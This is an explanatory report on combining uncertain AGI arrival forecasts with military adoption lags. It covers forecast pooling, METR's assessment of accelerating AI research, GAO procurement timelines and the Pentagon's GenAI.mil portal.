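# Combining uncertain AGI arrival dates with uncertain military adoption lags

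## Arrival dates, adoption lags and fielding dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, across a wide range of fields. Forecasters have spent years estimating when such a system will exist. A defence ministry needs to estimate a later date, when AGI will have changed what its own forces, or an opponent's, can do. The delay between the two dates is the time an armed force takes to get access to the technology, test it, buy it, train people to use it and spread it through its units. Both the arrival date and the delay are uncertain, and a forecast of the military date has to combine them.

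*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the U.S. Congress's annual National Defense Authorization Act, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse the forecast trajectory of AI models that could lead to AGI, draw up a strategy for adopting advanced AI, and assess how adversaries may use it. Its report is due by 31 January 2027.

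A planner on that committee's staff would probably start with a published forecast of AGI and the record of military procurement, which is slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon's major programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. The obvious next step is to add twelve years to a date from the forecast. Adding a lag to an arrival date is the right method, but most of the problems come from the numbers used.

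### The identity

The *arrival date* is the date on which an AI system, anywhere in the world, first meets a stated definition of AGI. The *adoption lag* is the time from the arrival date until a given armed force has fielded the capability at a stated scale. The *fielding date* is the date on which that force reaches that scale. It follows that

fielding date = arrival date + adoption lag.

If AGI arrived in 2035 and an army needed nine years to field it (both numbers are invented), the fielding date would be 2044. The fielding date is by definition the arrival date plus the adoption lag. Writing it this way is useful because a forecaster then has to say what each number measures.

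The word "stated" appears twice in those definitions because the definition of AGI and the scale of fielding can both vary. Forecasters define AGI, or something close to it, both as machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical worker and as machines that match the best human expert at virtually every mental task. The first kind would presumably arrive earlier. An army that wants one headquarters running on the new system will also reach its goal well before an army that wants it in every brigade. A forecast of a fielding date is therefore meaningful only if it specifies both the definition and the scale.

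### Describing an uncertain date

Nobody knows the arrival date or the lag, so each needs a *distribution*, which states how likely each possible value is. In an invented example, an army orders a new radio, and delivery could take 2, 3, 4, 5 or 16 years, each with a probability of 20%.

| Delivery time | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| 3 years | 20% | 40% |
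| 4 years | 20% | 60% |
| 5 years | 20% | 80% |
| 16 years | 20% | 100% |

The *cumulative probability* in the last column is the chance that delivery takes that long or less. The *median* is the value that the outcome is as likely to fall below as above, here 4 years. A *percentile* is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50th percentile. When there are only a few possible values, the convention is to take the lowest one at which the cumulative probability reaches that share, so the 80th percentile is 5 years and the 90th is 16. The *mean* is the sum of the values, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 6 years, which is longer than four of the five possible delivery times.

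That odd result is the work of the *tail*, the far end of the distribution, which in this case is the single 16-year outcome. Stretch it to 66 years and the median stays at 4 while the mean jumps from 6 to 16. A tail is *heavy* if very large values are far likelier than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. (In an exponential distribution, the chance of finishing in the next year stays the same however long the wait has already lasted.)

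Suppose the fifth outcome is cancellation. The *never-probability*, the chance that the event does not happen at all, or not before the forecast's last year, is 20%. The median is still 4 years, but the 90th percentile no longer exists. Neither does the mean, because a cancellation has no number of years to put into the sum. Cancellations are common enough to matter. GAO lists, for example, the M-10 Booker combat vehicle, which the Army terminated after more than seven years of development. So a forecaster who quotes a mean arrival date or a mean lag has usually assumed, without saying so, that the event will happen. Medians avoid that problem, but adding the median lag to the median arrival date does not generally give the median fielding date.

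### What an AGI forecast dates

People can mean different events by the term AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. *Capability existence* is the first time that a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working, but before it has any broad effect on society. The *onset of societal transformation* comes when the capability begins to have a measurable and sizeable effect on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

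Computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the third. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right. To find out whether they disagree, one would have to ask the researcher about jobs, or the economist about the laboratory. (Some disagreement does survive this treatment: the same review notes that people with similar training, looking at the same data and using the same definitions, still reach very different conclusions.)

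The framework puts the events in order but gives no durations. When US factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption, which Sarma and colleagues cite as evidence that the gaps can be long. They also warn against applying that figure to AI, because software can spread almost at once through cloud services and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. Both points seem fair, but they have limited relevance to armed forces, which must deal with secure networks, weapons testing and annual budgets.

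The arrival date belongs to the first stage. The fielding date is a version of the second, narrowed from society at large to one armed force. A shift in the military balance belongs to the third, so a fielding date is not quite the date of a military effect. The gap can be large if a force counts deliveries as fielding. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports the view of Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the institution assimilates it, and much less on the technology. It therefore makes sense to define the "stated scale" in terms of military units that can operate the system.

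A military capability can also have effects before anyone fields it. Pruet and colleagues observe that a state has a reason to strike first if it believes its opponent is about to gain a large advantage. A planner whose main worry is such a crisis should watch the arrival date, or even the run-up to it, more closely than the fielding date.

### Making the two clocks meet

The identity works only if the lag is measured from the same event that defines arrival. The sum counts some years twice if the lag starts before that event, and omits some if it starts after. Both mistakes are easy to make with published figures, because AGI forecasters and people who measure procurement have no reason to use the same events.

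Planners can easily count adoption time twice when they start from a forecast of "transformative AI". The term means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and forecasters often turn it into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the term is defined by effects, any date for transformative AI already includes the time that firms and governments spend deploying it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the capability first exists in year 0, an air force fields it in year 8, and the economy is visibly transformed in year 10. The air force's lag, counted from the capability, is 8 years. A planner who adds those 8 years to the forecast of transformative AI gets year 18, which is ten years too late. Counted from the transformation, the correct lag would be minus two years, and a negative lag is a fairly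 good sign that the starting event is wrong. Adding the lag to a forecast of the capability itself avoids the error.

Sometimes it is hard to tell which event a forecast dates, even with the question's wording at hand. In a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when "full automation of labor" would come. This meant that for every occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues say this estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." On the wording alone, the estimate is a first-stage date, so a planner may add the whole lag to it.

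The median date for full automation of occupations was about 70 years later than the median for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, although the two events sound nearly identical. Grace and her colleagues do not know why. It may be an effect of framing, since the occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs. They also think it possible that some respondents counted adoption despite the instruction not to. If so, the pooled answer mixes dates that include adoption with dates that do not, and no single lag is right for it. The question about tasks looks like the safer input.

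Procurement statistics tend to produce the other mistake. GAO's 12-year figure runs from the start of a programme to *initial operational capability*, which usually means that some units have received a system in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. The figure excludes any time between the technology's arrival and the start of the programme. Suppose that AGI arrives in year 0, the ministry spends three years deciding what it wants and finding the money, and the programme then takes the average 12 years. Initial capability comes in year 15. If the planner defines fielding as equipping half the force, and that takes another four years, the fielding date is year 19. Adding only 12 years to the arrival date would omit the three years before the programme starts and the four years after initial capability.

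The same statistic can also overstate the adoption lag, because programmes often start before their technology is ready. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. If a force began a 12-year AGI programme five years before AGI arrived, only seven years of it would fall after arrival. Whether the published average overstates or understates the lag therefore depends on when the programme starts relative to arrival, which the average does not show.

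An AGI system may exist inside a company for some time before anyone outside can use it or be sure that it exists, because of legal limits, commercial strategy or the difficulty of testing for general ability. Under the definitions used here, AGI has already arrived during this period, so the wait for access is part of the adoption lag.

### Whose fielding date

AGI has a single arrival date worldwide, but adoption lags, and therefore fielding dates, differ between armed forces. A forecast of when AGI will be fielded therefore has to specify which military it covers. The country whose company builds the first AGI still has to obtain it from that company, but the company is subject to its laws. Another country may have to buy access, copy the system or train its own, and the time this takes counts towards its lag.

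Forecasting a change in the balance of power requires fielding dates for at least two rivals. The *fielding gap* is the difference between their dates. To use invented dates again, if both field the capability in 2040, each is stronger in absolute terms but the gap is zero. If one fields it in 2040 and the other in 2046, the gap is six years. A forecast for the United States alone cannot distinguish these cases. Congress made assessing adversaries' trajectories a separate task from planning the Pentagon's own adoption, which makes sense because the gap depends on both rivals' dates.

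Some questions depend mainly on when an opponent fields a technology. Pruet and colleagues imagine a world in which, by 2030, AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of detection would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service life. They offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates. An American planner who wants to know when those submarines become easier to find needs an opponent's fielding date for a sensor. The opponent's lag would have to include the research that AGI speeds up as well as the time to build and install the equipment. The Pentagon's own speed in adopting AGI matters only for countermeasures.

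How much a gap of a given length matters depends on how AI capabilities improve as a country spends more on them. If they improve gradually, the side that is behind loses little by waiting, according to Pruet and colleagues. If they improve in abrupt jumps, even a small lead might be decisive.

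## Turning AGI forecasts into a probability distribution

Forecasters publish many dates for AGI, but rarely in a form that lets a planner add a lag. Most give a single year or a few percentiles for an event they define themselves, and they may state their assumptions elsewhere in the text. Turning such a forecast into a distribution takes four steps: record what the forecaster stated, fit a curve to it, allow for the chance that AGI never arrives, and remove the dates that have already passed. A planner who has several forecasts must then pool them.

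### Recording the event, the percentiles and the conditions

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives more detail than most forecasters. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) includes each author's estimate of when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

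| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters use versions of the same model. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles differ by 40 years, which is hard to guess from the medians. All three forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. An Automated Coder need not be AGI, since it could replace programmers and still be unable to plan a supply convoy.

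The group's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), covers two later milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose, working alone, over the best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters in the group now expect it in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The second milestone is much closer to what most people mean by AGI, so it is the one to use when estimating a fielding date.

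The sentence about the AI researcher includes the slowdown condition, but the one about white-collar work does not. The condition probably applies to both, because the August forecasts all assumed full speed, but a careful user would record it as unstated for white-collar work. This matters because a slowdown is a real possibility. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call while President Trump opposed it.

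To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an unconditional one, a planner needs the probability of a slowdown and a second forecast that assumes one happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that white-collar automation before 2028 has a 50% chance at full speed and a 10% chance under a slowdown, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

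The 35–65% figure is a range of probabilities for a single date, so it fixes at most one point on the curve. Because the range straddles 50%, the median could fall before or after the start of 2028.

Other groups expect AGI later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, and it released these results, its latest, in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the researchers gave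 even odds that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has separate questions for weaker and stronger versions of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues note that some of its criteria include robotics.

| Forecast | Event | Stated result | Date of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown | November 2026 |
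| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, by agreement of most panellists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | December 2024 |
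| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |

Definitions explain only part of this spread. The institute's panel counts a system as AGI if it beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project requires its white-collar AI to be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is presumably harder, yet expects it decades sooner. The two groups therefore also disagree about how AI will develop. They answered about six months apart, and a report published in between changed several people's minds.

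### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic is improving its Claude models. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It interviewed staff and had access to results from unreleased models and to figures on how the company trains its models and how much computing power it uses. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

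METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, also gives a narrower result: Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers statistical noise in the index. The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement about the acceleration itself, and a forecaster should use it, because the index could be misleading. It measures tasks that are easy to grade, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. (The error could also run the other way, if automating more of the research speeds it up further.)

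Forecasters cared as much about the cause of the acceleration as about its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not explain it. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

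When something happens that a forecaster gave a 4% chance, the forecaster has good reason to doubt the assumptions behind that number. If AI is already speeding up AI research, each improvement helps to produce the next, and the later milestones move closer too. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group checked the new date in several ways, including keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate. A straight-line projection of the recent pace gives the second half of 2027. A projection based on employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, though METR regards such self-reports as very weak evidence.

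Outsiders cannot check most of this and have to take the central number largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Scripps News adds that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which supports its independence, though AI companies give it access to their models.

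Not everyone who accepts the report accepts the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others are overreacting. Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much weaker performance on messy work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the fast forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less, so he and METR are mostly describing different companies.

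### Fitting a curve

A planner who needs the chance of arrival by 2040 will rarely find it among the published percentiles. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder is a useful test, with its median in January 2030 and its 90th percentile in October 2070. If the probability between those dates is spread evenly over the years, the chance of arrival by the start of 2040 is about 60%. If every doubling of the wait since August 2026 gets the same probability, the chance is about 71%. Both curves pass through the published points. (The group publishes its full curves, so nobody has to guess in this case, but most forecasters do not.)

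Standard curves can also miss the published points. AI Impacts asked each respondent for three points and then fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that two numbers describe completely. Such a curve can pass through two arbitrary points but generally not three. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a case in which the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

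Adamczewski blames part of this on the measure of fit. The original analysts minimised the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, which treats an error of five percentage points the same near 99% as near 50%, even though near 99% it can turn a remote possibility into a serious one. He recommends either using log loss, which penalises errors at the extremes more heavily, or fitting a flexible curve that passes through every stated point.

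Neither change affects the survey's overall result much, because errors in individual curves largely cancel out across a large sample. They don't cancel out for a planner who relies on a single forecaster. It seems sensible to try at least two curves that match all the stated points, and to treat any answer that depends on which curve is used as unknown.

### Allowing for the chance that AGI never arrives

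The Forecasting Research Institute's two numbers show why this step is easy to get wrong. Someone who reads "median 2050" might conclude that the panel thinks AGI as likely as not by 2050. But that median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which has an 80% chance. For any year before 2100,

chance of AGI by that year = 80% × chance of AGI by that year, given arrival before 2100.

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 80% × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50% / 80% = 62.5%, so the overall median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution, which falls after 2050. If the later half of the conditional probability were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, the overall median would fall around the middle of 2062. If it thinned out towards 2100 instead, the median would come earlier. The overall distribution has no 90th percentile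 before 2100, whatever the curve, because the total probability never rises above 80% in that period.

Both inputs are medians across panellists, and together they may not match any one panellist's forecast. In a panel of three, for example, one member might give AGI a 95% chance before 2100 with a conditional median of 2050, another 80% and 2070, and the third 30% and 2035. The medians are 80% and 2050, which none of them gave. The shortcut, halving the 80%, again gives a 40% chance by 2050, but the average of the panellists' own chances by that year is at most about 39% and could be as low as 21%. It is better to work out each panellist's overall curve and then combine the curves, but this requires the individual answers.

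The missing 20% includes people who think AGI is impossible and people who expect it in the 22nd century. In its central case, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, started with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible and ended with only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Most of the remaining 80% was the chance that AGI would arrive after 2100. Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI, so his dates are of little use now. For a military plan that ends in 2060, AGI being impossible and AGI arriving after 2100 have the same effect.

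### Removing dates that have passed

Forecasts go out of date as time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within 20, and five years have now passed without it. The remaining 90% of the probability has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance of arrival by the original 20-year mark is now (50% − 10%) / 90%, or about 44%, and the new median is the old 55th percentile. Any probability that AGI never arrives also has to be scaled up, so 20% would become about 22%.

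The calculation assumes that everyone can tell whether AGI has arrived. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that it already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small and the poll is weak evidence about AI itself, but it shows that people may not agree on which past dates to remove from a loosely worded forecast.

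Rescaling also accounts for only one fact, that AGI has not arrived. It can only move the median later or leave it unchanged, even though other developments since the forecast may be reasons to expect AGI sooner. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated the proof. Updating that survey by rescaling alone would still move its AGI forecast later. If the same people have made a newer forecast, it is better to use that than to rescale the old one.

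### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts asks about the same events in more than one way, which gives a rare measure of how much the wording matters. In its 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the number of years until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 20 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and their median was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. On Adamczewski's figures, asking for a probability instead of a date doubled the forecast time to a 50% chance.

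Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a bigger effect. The survey's combined estimate was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, a difference of 69 years. Some respondents may have included adoption time despite being told not to. If they did, a planner who added a military lag to 2116 would count some of that time twice.

Deployment time can hardly explain the whole difference. Sixty-nine years is far longer than the two to four decades that American factories needed to benefit from electricity. The difference has also shrunk quickly, from about 104 years in the 2022 survey, going by the dates Sarma and colleagues report, to 56 years in the latest one. Researchers seem unlikely to have changed their minds that much within three years about how long businesses take to adopt a technology. More probably, many of them have no settled view on a date so far off, so their answers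 depend on how the question is worded.

Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and weights them equally, which produces a median of 2073. That is reasonable for summarising what researchers think. For estimating a fielding date, the tasks question alone is still the safer base case, and the later dates are useful for testing how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

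In the tasks question only, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", a condition that should be recorded with the forecast.

### Pooling several forecasters

Suppose a planner equally trusts two forecasters, one whose median is 2027 and another whose median is 2050. Averaging the dates gives 2038 or 2039, which matches neither forecast. The planner should instead average the probabilities that the two forecasters give to each year.

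For example, suppose one forecaster puts 50% on 2027 and 25% each on 2028 and 2029, while a second puts 25% on 2049, 50% on 2050 and 25% on 2051. Pooling the forecasts halves each of these figures, so half the probability falls in 2027–2029, half in 2049–2051, and none in between. A ministry that prepared for 2038 would be about ten years too late or too early.

The median is a poor summary of such a distribution. With equal weights, it is 2029, the first year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. If the second forecaster gets 51% of the weight, the median jumps to 2049, even though the probabilities barely change. A planner should therefore use the whole distribution when adding the adoption lag.

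Averaging dates fails when some answers are extreme. Among respondents to the 2023 survey who gave a date for full automation of occupations, the median forecast reached a 50% chance after 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. Averaging dates also cannot include a forecaster who thinks AGI may never come, whereas if one forecaster gives a 0% chance that AGI never comes and another gives 40%, those probabilities average to 20%.

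A reasonable objection to averaging probabilities is that it nearly ignores very confident forecasters. Adamczewski compares a pair who say 1% and 10% with a pair who say 0.1% and 10%. The averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second pair. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2% and 1.0%. But with that method, a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the result, and many respondents gave those answers. Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year, with very low confidence that it is an improvement. The plain average is good enough for most planning, and it still reflects minority views.

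Equal weights are only a starting point. Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months, and that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. This is a reason to give forecasters who expect faster progress more weight than they would have had in 2025. The case for doing so is limited, because Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue over a short period, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

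Ten forecasts may rest on fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Several forecasters who moved their dates forward in November did so after reading METR's report, so an error in METR's estimate would make all of their forecasts wrong.

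## Estimating how long militaries take to adopt

Hardly anyone publishes forecasts of the adoption lag, so a planner has to estimate its distribution from how long armed forces took to adopt earlier technologies. It is simpler to treat the lag as a single duration, and ask how long comparable efforts took from start to finish, than to estimate stages such as getting access, testing, buying and training separately. The stages can overlap, as when an army trains instructors while still testing the technology, so adding their average lengths counts the shared months twice. The stages also tend to run late together, because a shortage of money or engineers slows them all.

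### Major weapons programmes

GAO's annual assessment of American weapons is probably the fullest public record of such durations. The July 2026 edition covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes. Of these, 75 are "major defense acquisition programs", 23 are on a faster route, and six have yet to start formally. A programme generally counts as major if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on its research and development, or more than $4.5 billion on procurement. The list is therefore mostly ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites.

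| Status of the 75 major programmes | Number | Average time from programme start to initial capability |
|---|---|---|
| Have reached initial capability | 43 | 132 months (measured) |
| Have not reached it, but have a planned date | 17 | 149 months (planned) |
| Report no date, or the date is classified | 15 | – |

GAO puts the overall average at just over 12 years, but the weighted average of the 60 programmes with dates is about 137 months, or 11.4 years. GAO's figure fits only the programmes that have yet to deliver, which plan to take an average of 149 months. Programmes that have delivered took an average of 132 months. The difference is small, but GAO doubts the plans. Over the past year, two programmes officially moved their dates by more than 12 months, and eight others postponed tests or production decisions that must happen before delivery. The Navy has moved the date for its Columbia-class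 submarine by six months, although it estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule.

Adoption time is measured here from the start of a programme to initial operational capability, but both dates depend on how they are defined. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle joined the faster acquisition route in 2018, but the Pentagon counts its time from 2021, when the Army first committed money. The Air Force declared initial capability for its KC-46A tanker in October 2024, although the programme had not reached a separate milestone called "required assets available". For AGI, a planner also has to add the years before the programme starts and the years after the first units have the system.

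A snapshot of current programmes probably contains too many slow ones, because a programme that takes 15 years appears in more annual assessments than one that takes five. Programmes that the Pentagon cancels disappear from later assessments, which makes the Pentagon's record look better than it was.

### The five-year route

The Pentagon's faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", is intended to produce a prototype or field a nearly finished system within five years. GAO found that programmes on this route are ending without a capability ready to field, so five years may be too short an estimate of the lag, even for a force in a hurry.

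The main reason is that 18 of 40 programmes entered the route with immature technology. Engineers grade technology on a nine-step readiness scale, and GAO counts anything below step 7 as immature, or below step 6 for satellites. Some programmes entered at step 3 or 4. The F-15EX fighter entered at step 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years, while new engines for the B-52 bomber should provide their first capability 14 years after that programme joined the route. The Navy's air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile left the route ahead of schedule without delivering anything, so an analyst who measured time spent on the route would mistake it for a quick success.

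Whether AGI would count as mature on arrival is debatable. The system would exist by definition, whereas many of these programmes began before their technology did. But step 7 requires a demonstration in a realistic setting, and running a model in a company's data centre doesn't show that it would work on a submarine.

### Commercial software

The Pentagon is aiming for a much shorter lag when it buys finished AI models. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, it ordered its digital and AI office to get the latest models to users "within 30 days of public release" and made this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026).

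The record of GenAI.mil is a useful check on that target. GenAI.mil, a portal through which military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) recounts that officials said at the time that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026. Even as late as mid-June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a date that was about two months too early.

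Claude never arrived. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. According to Vincent, the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that the government had acted illegally.

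The lag on this portal was nine months from the December announcement and almost four years from ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. Neither figure is a fair test of the 30-day target, which applies to new versions of models, since a company that has already passed the security checks may be able to update its product quickly. The lag for AGI would depend a lot on who builds it. First access might take weeks if the company already has an approved product on military networks, but the wait has no obvious upper limit if the company is in a legal dispute with the government.

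Use of the GenAI.mil portal grew very quickly after it opened. It had 80,000 daily users in December and 1.5 million in June (Constantin, 2026), almost 1.7 million users by the start of July (Kelley, 2026), and more than 2 million in one week in late September (Graham, 2026). These counts may not be comparable, since Constantin's are daily and Graham's is weekly. Still, about two-thirds of the roughly three million eligible people seem to have used the portal within ten months of its launch.

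If the stated scale is "most personnel have access to a chatbot", the lag is under a year, but few planners would accept that as a change in military power. The portal's version of ChatGPT handles unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Evidence from units is patchier. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes the head of a Pentagon task force, who said in November 2026 that an AI agent built alongside the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The Army also built a chatbot for its recruiters in less than three months. These are officials' accounts of their own successes. Spreading the task force's tools to other units also takes time, because it relies on trained enthusiasts to carry them there. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) relays an October report that the Marine Corps had told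 units at every level to give authorised personnel accounts on the Maven Smart System, a military AI platform, though marines with accounts may use them little.

The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials on ten of them. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the oversight office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 steps in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

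It is hard to tell whether this shortage lengthens or shortens the lag. Weak testing and training may delay units that need help. But the shortage may also be part of why adoption is so fast, since the Department of War's strategy treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". If units field a system quickly but withdraw it after a serious failure, the measured lag would be misleadingly short. One remedy is to count a capability as fielded only if units still use it a year later.

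### What older technologies suggest

Electricity is a common comparison for AI, and armed forces took roughly 70 years to adopt it widely. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, treat it as a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs changes in other technologies before it is fully useful. The first dynamos for industry date from the 1870s, and Ding and Dafoe date the end of military electrification, when electricity had spread across a wide range of military uses, to the Second World War.

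Single uses came much sooner. The French used searchlights against the Prussians during the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War. By 1914, about half of the ships in the British battle fleet could each fire their guns together from one central trigger. An observer in 1914 could have put the lag at almost nothing, about 40 years, or some unknown longer period, depending on how widespread use had to be to count as adoption. Ding and Dafoe do not count the purchase of one dynamo as adoption, and a single login to GenAI.mil seems similar.

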